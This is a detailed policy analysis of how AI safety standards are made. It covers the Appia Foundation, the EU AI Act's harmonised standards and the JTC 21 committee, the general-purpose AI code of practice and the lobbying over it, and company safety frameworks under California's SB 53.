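### Bringing in safety institutes

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes giving more of the standards work to AI safety institutes, government bodies whose technical staff test models. It compares three groups of countries that could write standards together. The first group is the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, ten countries and the European Union, which committed in 2024 to promoting international AI standards.

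| Who would write the standard | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A globally inclusive group, like SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

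These ratings are judgements, but the trade-off they describe is real. A large group takes longer to agree. Roberts and Ziosi found in their interviews that efforts to include more people in standards committees had slowed the work, partly because newcomers reopened nearly settled questions.

The suggested uses are harder to defend. The proposal assigns safety thresholds to the group it rates lowest for legitimacy, on the grounds that like-minded countries share an attitude to risk, but those thresholds would also affect people in other countries. The proposal also assigns methods for interpreting models, a difficult research problem, to the inclusive group, which it rates low for expertise. Roberts and Ziosi's argument supports the opposite choice, because a slow formal committee is badly suited to methods that researchers are still developing. SC 42 could do better with incident plans,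 because countries can agree on whom to notify and how quickly without first settling a scientific question.

Safety institutes have one clear advantage over a consortium, because voters can replace the governments that run them. That also makes them less stable. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A new government is entitled to change an institute's priorities, but this makes it harder to rely on institutes, as the proposal does, to keep international standards focused on safety.

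### What the Appia Foundation adds

The Appia Foundation is trying to supply the detail that general standards leave out. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, launched it on 17 June 2026 with 13 members. They include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens, the insurer Armilla AI and companies that assess AI systems. Appia's specifications will turn the requirements of standards such as ISO/IEC's into criteria that an assessor can check, with guidance on how to do so.

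They will also let companies reuse each other's evidence. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company supplies the language model, a second adapts it to judge applicants, a contractor connects it to the employer's personnel system, and the employer's own staff configure it. Under Appia's plan, the first company would show that the model meets the criteria, and the others could rely on that evidence instead of testing the model again. This would save a small company a lot of money. But if the criteria for the model were too lax, everyone further down the chain would rely on the same weak evidence.

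The Appia project supports Roberts and Ziosi's prediction about where AI companies would put their effort. Their interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from the formal standards bodies, but OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the company helped found Appia and hopes the project's work will let third parties check whether companies conform to standards.

Appia's members write the specifications. The Appia Foundation plans an advisory board with people from universities, governments and civil society, but advising will give them less influence than voting would. The foundation also encourages companies to join early, while they can still influence the criteria. Büthe and Mattli's research on older standards bodies suggests that this is good advice for companies, and that outsiders who wait for a public draft will have much less influence. Appia will improve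 on ISO in one respect by letting anyone read its specifications for free, although some users may still have to buy the ISO standards that the specifications refer to.

The foundation claims no regulatory authority and says meeting its criteria doesn't establish compliance with the law. Insurance could still make the criteria hard to avoid. Armilla AI's chief executive expects them to help insurers price AI risk, so a developer that ignored them might pay more for cover.

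Some specifications could also become ISO/IEC standards. The Joint Development Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts Appia, achieved this in 2020 with OpenChain, its specification for complying with open-source licences. It used a route that let approved organisations submit finished texts. The 2026 directives replace that route with a new adoption process, which recognised outside organisations can still use. National bodies would vote on an Appia text, but Appia's members would already have made most of the choices in it. Roberts and Ziosi warned that the older shortcuts risked corporate capture because the texts received less scrutiny. If Appia's criteria became an international standard through the new process, a government that wanted stricter ones might have to defend them under trade law.

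## European harmonised standards under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on private standards bodies to turn its general requirements into technical rules. Unlike ISO or a consortium of developers, these bodies work within a constitutional order. The European Parliament helped write the law, the European Commission can refuse the standards, and the EU's courts can interpret them. These powers give public authorities real control over a finished standard, but they give outsiders much less influence over the drafting. They also leave open who should decide how much risk people must accept.

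The standards support the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or forms part of a medical device. General-purpose models, including those of frontier developers, come under separate rules and a code of practice.

### How a requirement becomes a standard

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it, to manage the system's risks. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and ensure the remaining risk is acceptable. A company that sells a recruitment tool must therefore check whether the tool disadvantages women, but the Act doesn't specify which test to use or how large a gap between men and women is too large.

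The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to draft standards for the AI Act. It made the request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and amended it in 2025. The request covered ten topics, including risk management. CEN and CENELEC accepted it and must report every six months on their progress and on who takes part.

JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that seven of its officials follow the committee's work as non-voting observers.

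One early dispute was over how much to borrow from ISO. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes a push by large American companies to reuse ISO/IEC 42001 as the Act's standard for quality management. The dispute delayed work on that standard by more than a year. ISO/IEC 42001 deals mainly with risks to the organisation, whereas the Act deals with risks to people. An expert who sat on both committees told the group that ISO's definition would have let companies weigh profit against human rights. The Commission eventually ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for this part of the Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which satisfies Microsoft's supplier programme, therefore doesn't give a company the legal benefit of a harmonised standard.

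JTC 21's draft standard on risk management went to CEN's members for comment in May 2026. Under CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a provider would first set criteria for acceptable risk. It would then identify hazards, including foreseeable misuse, and estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm could be. It would add safeguards, test the system, judge the remaining risk, and keep collecting information after the system went on sale. But the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the recruitment company would still decide how large a gap between men and women to accept.

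Once CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission assesses it. Outside consultants usually do this work, and for earlier standards the Commission used Ernst & Young, which also has staff on JTC 21. For AI, the Commission has decided to use its own specialists. In February 2025, they did a trial review of all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. Their checklist covers whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could repeat its tests.

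If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Providers that follow the standard are then presumed to conform to the requirements it covers. A national authority can still investigate them, but it has to show that their system breaks the law. Providers may instead prove compliance in another way, but few are likely to try, because that would mean more work and less certainty.

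The quality-management standard, EN 18286, has reached this stage, but the risk-management standard has not. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the public comment period for EN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. A formal approval vote closed on 11 June, and the catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 4 August as the publication date. The Commission later published the reference, making EN 18286 the first standard to give a presumption of conformity with part of the AI Act, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. The presumption covers only Article 17, on quality management, so a company that fully complied with EN 18286 would still have to show separately that its recruitment tool, for example, met Article 9, on risk management.

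### What the courts allow

The oldest legal limit on delegation comes from a 1958 ruling by the Court of Justice. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that evened out the cost of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a payment demand. The Court ruled that a public authority can delegate only clearly defined executive powers and must be able to supervise their use. An authority cannot delegate wide discretion to make policy, because that would shift responsibility to people the treaty had not given it to.

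Defenders of harmonised standards answer that Meroni doesn't apply to them, or that the system satisfies it, because following a standard is voluntary and the Commission decides whether to give it legal effect. Critics reply that the committee makes the real choices if companies have no practical alternative and the Commission mostly accepts what it receives. The Court has never used Meroni to strike down the system, but the critics' argument is stronger for AI than for most products because a word like "acceptable" leaves so much open to interpretation.

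The Court of Justice moved harmonised standards closer to public law in *James Elliott Construction* in 2016. An Irish builder had used crushed stone under a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors cracked because the stone contained pyrite, which can expand. The sales contract referred to an Irish standard based on a European harmonised one. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard even though a private body had written it. The Court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference appears in the Official Journal.

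This ruling relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, including what the Court called "detailed monitoring". The Commission has since revised its template for standards requests and has written guidance for the officials who check standards. It has also started publishing references to the standards in the part of the Official Journal that contains legislation. But it maintains that it has no power to interfere with technical content if the committee follows the procedure and meets the legal requirements. That position is hard to reconcile with strong public control when the technical content includes a choice about people's rights.

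If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them without paying. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment, ruling that there was an overriding public interest in free access to the law.

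The ruling threatens the income that standards bodies earn from selling their texts. ISO and the IEC, whose standards CEN and CENELEC often adopt, responded by bringing Case T-631/24 in the General Court. While the case was pending, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that it made the future of this business model uncertain. The standards bodies' concern is reasonable, since somebody has to pay for meetings and editing. If they replaced sales with higher membership fees, small organisations might no longer be able to afford to help write the standards, even if they could read them for free.

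Free access also begins late. The Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the 2024 ruling doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, replied in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided this question. She also raised the secrecy of the participant list. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, though she has only public pressure to enforce this.

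The content of a standard is harder still to challenge. Under the EU treaties, someone who wants a court to annul a general EU act must normally show that it affects them directly and, in most cases, individually. A woman who thinks a standard lets recruitment tools discriminate would probably fail this test because the standard affects millions of other applicants in the same way. She could instead sue a company in a national court and ask the court to refer a question about the standard to the Court of Justice. But she would have to discover that the tool had rejected her, pay for the case, and persuade judges to question a technical document that the Commission had already approved.

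Governments and the European Parliament can challenge a standard more easily. Once the Commission has published the reference to it, they can formally object that the standard doesn't fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to find out who was writing the AI standards. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants, and their code of conduct prohibits experts from revealing each other's identity or employer. The group searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to JTC 21, then added people whom others had clearly described as members and a few more from conference biographies and similar pages.

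Of the 143 people it found, 78 (55 per cent) worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

This is useful evidence, but it can't show that business had a majority on the committee. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 had more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, the count missed 57 of them, and the true share for companies and consultancies could have been between 39 and 68 per cent. Consultants may also have more reason than civil servants to advertise their membership. The group acknowledged that it could not confirm every claim, but saw no reason to suspect a bias in who reported membership. *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge's June 2026 study of how the EU controls its standards bodies, cites a later figure of more than 1,000 experts, which makes the sample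 look smaller.

The committee's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a list. CEN and CENELEC later replied to the Ombudsman's inquiry. They defended their openness but did not dispute the count. They pointed out that anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national member. They also said they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

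The Commission first acknowledged that industry was still in the majority and called this normal for technical work. In February 2026 it instead cited a survey by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check how many people answered or whether "independents" include consultants. A public register of the experts' employers would settle most of this dispute, as it would for ISO's SC 42.

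A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text. Another expert recalled that people from seven countries who made very similar arguments turned out to have the same line manager.

### Votes and public money

The EU has tried to limit corporate influence through a 2022 regulation that lets only national standards bodies make decisions on standards the Commission has requested. Its main target was ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies could vote directly. The Commission had complained that ETSI gave "uneven voting power to certain corporate interests".

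The reform changed less for AI standards, because national bodies already held the votes in CEN and CENELEC. Companies can also still influence those bodies from inside. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry supplied more than half of the members of the French AI committee and 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch one. Two of the 89 people on the British committee came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation leader must present the position the national committee has agreed.

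The second measure is EU funding for four organisations that represent groups that would otherwise struggle to take part: small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. Each organisation has a right to join the committees but no vote.

| Organisation | Interest | Average EU grant per year, for all standards work | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk and quality management |
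| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

This is close to what Cohen and Rogers recommended, and it has had some effect. An organisation for small businesses, not a large technology company, leads the group that drafted the risk-management standard. But the grants have to pay for standards work on every product from toys to machinery. The funding also doesn't guarantee access to ISO, where much of the European text originates. Some ISO and IEC committees have rejected applications from three of the four organisations.

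### Can a committee decide what is fair?

Earlier harmonised standards mostly dealt with physical safety, such as whether a toy catches fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights as well, and critics object that protecting these rights requires value choices that technical committees have no authority to make.

Suppose a recruitment tool assesses 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women. One version wrongly rejects 40 men and 60 women, and another wrongly rejects 55 of each. The first makes fewer mistakes, 100 instead of 110, but the second treats men and women equally. As with the biological threshold, expertise can't settle whether equality is worth ten more mistakes. If JTC 21 wrote a rule that favoured either version, it would be making that choice for millions of job applicants who couldn't vote the committee out.

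The usual reply is that elected legislators made the important choice when they required high-risk systems to protect fundamental rights, and that the committee only works out how. The Commission can also reject a standard that protects those rights poorly. Its refusal to accept ISO/IEC 42001 shows that this power is real. No public authority has a comparable power over the private consortium of six developers.

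As a further safeguard, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications if standards are late or don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. These are the Commission's own technical rules, and they carry the same presumption of conformity. National governments vote on them in a committee. This power means the Commission doesn't have to accept a poor standard for lack of an alternative. In February 2026, however, the Commission said it had no plans to write common specifications for AI, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

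These powers only partly answer the objection. The legislature's requirement that risk be "acceptable" doesn't determine which version of the recruitment tool to choose. The Commission can refuse a standard, but refusing one causes more delay, and officials who reject a text as too technical or too vague may never discuss the value choice in public.

The draft on risk management lets the provider set the threshold for discrimination. This avoids the problem critics feared most, that the committee would set it, but a company has even less claim to make that choice. An annex gives advice on fundamental rights, but it is only informative, so a provider could follow the standard without following the annex. If the Commission accepted this text, companies with very different thresholds could all claim the presumption of conformity, just as they can all earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

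Leaving thresholds open has some merit, because a gap that is tolerable in a film recommendation may be intolerable in hiring, and no single number would suit every high-risk system. Providers would also have to base their criteria on objective evidence and keep records that an authority could inspect. But the EU could set limits for the most common uses, such as recruitment and credit, through legislation or common specifications, and leave the measurement methods to JTC 21. The draft may still change, and the Commission has a reason to ask for more because its own checklist includes a rule against arbitrary choices.

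### Late standards and a later law

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025. By October of that year many drafts were far behind, and the boards of CEN and CENELEC approved exceptional measures. Small groups of experts who were already active would finish six delayed drafts. A standard that received a positive vote at the public comment stage could be published without the usual final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) adds that the committee would then deal with the comments in the next version of the standard.

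Supporters thought the shortcut balanced speed and openness, since everyone could still comment. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned it could undermine consensus. They had good reason to worry, because Joerges defended standards bodies on the grounds that they consider comments and ask their members to ratify the text. The shortcut could delay the consideration of comments and remove the ratification vote. Hennessy and Mügge call the measures unprecedented and suggest that if the Commission pushed for them, it may have damaged the standards' legitimacy to get the standards sooner. The committee's first important standard, EN 18286, seems to have had a final vote anyway, in which case the committee didn't use the whole shortcut.

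Despite these measures, the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Its preamble gives late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, credit and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
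| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Job applicants will therefore wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, partly because private committees missed their deadlines. Elected legislators approved the postponement and can be held accountable for it. But JTC 21's slow progress influenced when a public law would apply, whether or not anyone on the committee intended this. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large companies of causing delays on purpose, although the organisation offered no direct proof.

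The new dates don't depend on when the standards are ready, so companies have less to gain from further delay. A Luxembourg government factsheet from Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, including the risk management standard. If that standard isn't ready by December 2027, companies that sell recruitment tools will have to comply with Article 9 without it, unless the Commission writes common specifications or legislators postpone the law again.

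## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

Until harmonised standards cover the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind every developer that sells a model in the EU.

Signing the code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. A guide by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), notes that the code gives no presumption of conformity. The main benefit of signing is practical, since enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they keep to the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A company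 that doesn't sign has to prove compliance some other way, with less certainty about what the Commission will accept.

### Who drafted it, and in which meetings

In the summer of 2024 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, invited companies, civil society groups and academics to take part. It appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, among them the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office chose them partly for their independence, which included having no financial interests. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting online on 30 September.

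Developers joined the same meetings as everyone else and also had workshops alone with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) says these workshops were held because developers were the code's main addressees. Participants could repeat what they heard there but not who said it, and the AI Office promised to give everyone else high-level minutes.

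The first workshop took place on 23 October, before the chairs had shared a first draft. That draft drew on the workshop and on 427 submissions to a public consultation. Büthe and Mattli's research suggests that this early access helped developers.

The chairs received another 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. They warned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that changes made in response to feedback might not remain in the final code. The third draft appeared in March 2025. The Act had set a deadline of 2 May, but the chairs finished the code more than two months late, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect.

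### What the safety chapter requires

The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model falls into this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The chairs had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would come under these rules, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025). They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to prevent this.

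*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

1. The developer sets risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached.
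2. It works out how an attacker might use the model, then tests the model at least as skilfully as that attacker could. The testers also need access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
3. Independent outside evaluators run tests too. The developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and still failed to appoint qualified evaluators.
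4. The developer adds a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards such as limiting access to vetted users, and repeat the assessment.
5. It sends the AI Office a report with its reasons and test results, normally by the time it releases the model.

After release, the developer must give independent evaluators free access for further research. It can't retaliate against those who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. ISO/IEC 42001 has no comparable provisions for outsiders.

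Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. They have two days after learning that their model was involved in a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

The developer decides how much help with a biological weapon is too much, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001, but the code requires it to justify its choice to a public authority. The authority receives the report with only the redactions that national security law requires. The public gets a summary, without sensitive commercial information, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A biologist who wanted to dispute the threshold might therefore not know the full reasons for it.

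Some of the code's requirements can also change without an amendment. The code often requires the "state of the art", which means the forefront of research and goes beyond "best practice". It defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best. This keeps the code up to date but gives developers some influence over how much it requires of them.

### How discrimination left the compulsory list

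*Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German campaign group LobbyControl, traces how the drafts of the code treated one risk. The investigation ended before the chairs finished the final text, which changed the rule on that risk again.

| Date | Treatment of large-scale, illegal discrimination |
|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Developers must assess it as a systemic risk |
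| Lobbying papers from Google and Microsoft | Both companies ask, in identical wording, to make it optional |
| Third draft, March 2025 | It moves to a list of risks for "potential consideration" |
| Final code, July 2025 | Developers must consider discrimination when they look for systemic risks, but may conclude that it isn't one |

The third draft made the change Google and Microsoft wanted, but this doesn't prove that their papers caused it. The chairs also had a legal reason for the change, since older and weaker models discriminate too, so the risk may not be specific to the most advanced ones. CDT, a digital rights group, rejected this reading in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), arguing that the Act's preamble gives bias and discrimination as examples of the risks these models pose.

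Other civil society groups appealed to scientific evidence. The 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) quotes an international scientific report that treats biased outputs, privacy violations and child sexual abuse material as well-established harms of general-purpose AI. This evidence shows that the harms are serious but helps little with the legal question, because harms that are already common are harder to describe as specific to the newest models. The argument from the preamble is stronger because the same legislators approved both the preamble and the definition.

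Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also objected. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of big tech* (2025) reports that members urged Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, to reject the code if necessary. After these complaints, the chairs partly reversed their changes in the final text.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model rates women's job applications lower than men's. Under the final code, the developer must put discrimination on its initial list of risks. It then asks whether the risk is specific to the model's advanced capabilities. If its older models had the same bias, it could answer no and remove discrimination from the list, which it could not do with biological weapons. The code would then not require it to set an acceptable level for the risk or bring in outside evaluators. Instead, the company that turns the model into a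 recruitment tool would have to deal with the bias, under rules for high-risk systems that don't apply until December 2027.

### Complaints from both sides

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also argued that the developers' workshops gave them privileged access. US companies made up nearly half of those reportedly invited. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops, and insiders said they never received the promised minutes. If the insiders are right, the AI Office broke its own procedure, which Buchanan and Keohane would count against its legitimacy. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* claims that leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

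In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. A representative of Article 19, a free-expression group, said people could react only with emojis. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes the meetings more favourably, as a chance to give verbal feedback, question the chairs and answer polls. The accounts don't necessarily conflict, because participants could apply for speaking slots, though the deadline sometimes passed before they had seen the document. Civil society groups didn't get their own workshop until after the third draft, when they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

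The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a partner award from Microsoft, and another member of the consortium had several large technology companies as paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a democratic problem. The two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

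Much of this evidence comes from anonymous insiders who spoke to campaigners. The Commission had not replied to the campaigners before they published. Its earlier justification, that developers needed to discuss rules written mainly for them, is reasonable but does not explain the missing minutes. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, described the process as a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

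Google also complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, and Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government's mission to the EU also sent a letter against the code. An industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, sets out detailed demands that can be compared with the final text.

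| Industry request | Final code |
|---|---|
| Make outside evaluation optional | Still compulsory, with the two exceptions above |
| Take harmful manipulation off the compulsory list | Still one of the four compulsory risks |
| Drop reports on near misses | Developers report near-miss data only where it seems connected to a serious incident |
| Drop required qualifications for internal test teams | A doctorate or three years' relevant experience, for example, is now only indicative |

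Developers therefore lost some important arguments. In their statement, the chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but considered the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

### Signatures and enforcement

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) had counted 26 a year earlier. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove in other ways that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

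For the first year, the Commission could not enforce the duties behind the code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

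A signatory that skips an outside evaluation now risks a Commission investigation as well as bad publicity, though the Commission would have to show that the company had broken the Act and not merely the code. The Commission has the same powers over Meta, which did not sign the code. The code may still serve as an informal benchmark for Meta, because officials will find it easier to judge an unfamiliar method by comparing it with the one they have already accepted.

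These powers depend on having enough expert staff. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and recommended reviewing the safety chapter about every two years. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the discretion left to developers could weaken the limits on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, discusses how to apply the code consistently. It could help officials spot problems, but it also gives companies a regular say in what vague terms mean.

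### How the code reaches other countries

The Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers usually sell much the same model in many countries, and the result of a test for biological risk doesn't depend on the country. Once a company has run the test for the AI Office, it has little reason to run a weaker one elsewhere. Security measures against model theft also protect people outside Europe. But a company can offer different safeguards in different countries or keep a model out of Europe, so people elsewhere don't automatically benefit.

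Templates can also spread the code's requirements. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers' safety policies. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, based it mainly on the code and secondarily on other sources, including California's SB 53. A developer that used the template could adopt European requirements without being legally obliged to. Because most leading American developers have signed the code, it could also serve as evidence of the industry consensus that SB 53 mentions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's safety chapter might shape global expectations for frontier AI (CSET 2025).

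### Public or private?

The code mixes public and private rule-making. Elected legislators authorised it in the AI Act and set the duties it explains. A public authority appointed the chairs, joined representatives of the member states in judging the code adequate, and now enforces the Act. But the chairs were not public officials, the code drew on companies' existing safety policies, and each signatory sets its own thresholds.

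The process also resembled the bargaining that Grimm criticised, because the Commission needed the companies to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if they refused, so the authorities wanted to concede enough to win their signatures. However, Grimm worried most about promises that replace legislation, and here the legislation came first. If the talks had failed, the Act's duties would still have applied, and the Commission could have written common rules itself. The European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had announced this fallback at the start.

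The Commission owes the public most of the justification for the code because it chose the drafters and the procedure, and accepted a text that lets a developer decide that discrimination isn't a systemic risk. It can't answer critics by saying that independent experts wrote the code. Developers owe a separate justification for the thresholds they choose, and currently give it in full only to the AI Office.

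People who disagree with these choices have few ways to challenge them. A developer can ask the EU's courts to review a fine, but a job applicant or a vaccine researcher would struggle to get a court to review the code. The European Parliament never voted on the text. Parliament and national governments could change the Act, but that would take years. The Commission can also make the code generally valid across the EU through an implementing act, a legal measure on which member states vote in committee. That would make the code's public character clearer, but neither Parliament nor anyone outside the EU would vote on it.

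## Company safety frameworks and the Frontier Model Forum

The European code drew on safety policies that developers had written for themselves. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then promises. For instance, if a model became able to give real help with a biological weapon, Anthropic would adopt stricter safeguards before going further. No law required the policy, and Anthropic could rewrite it. Yet within about two years most leading developers had a similar document, and California had made such documents compulsory.

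### How a company policy became a legal duty

OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies would push each other towards better safeguards and their policies would become industry standards or inform legislation.

Governments helped spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies, including xAI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had agreed to publish such frameworks. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The commitments included no means of enforcement. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and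 Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted similar frameworks.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Besides writing, publishing and following a framework, a large frontier developer must:

- publish any major change to the framework within 30 days, with its reasons
- publish a report when it releases a new frontier model
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
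- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework

The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

SB 53 lets each developer decide how likely a catastrophe may be before it has to hold a model back. The law defines a catastrophe, roughly, as one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus by more than one percentage point, and another sets its limit at 20 points. If the first releases a model that adds two points, it has broken its framework and may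 have to pay a penalty, while the second can release a model that adds 15 points and comply. A cautious lawyer would advise both companies to promise less, and only the fear of bad publicity gives them a reason to promise more.

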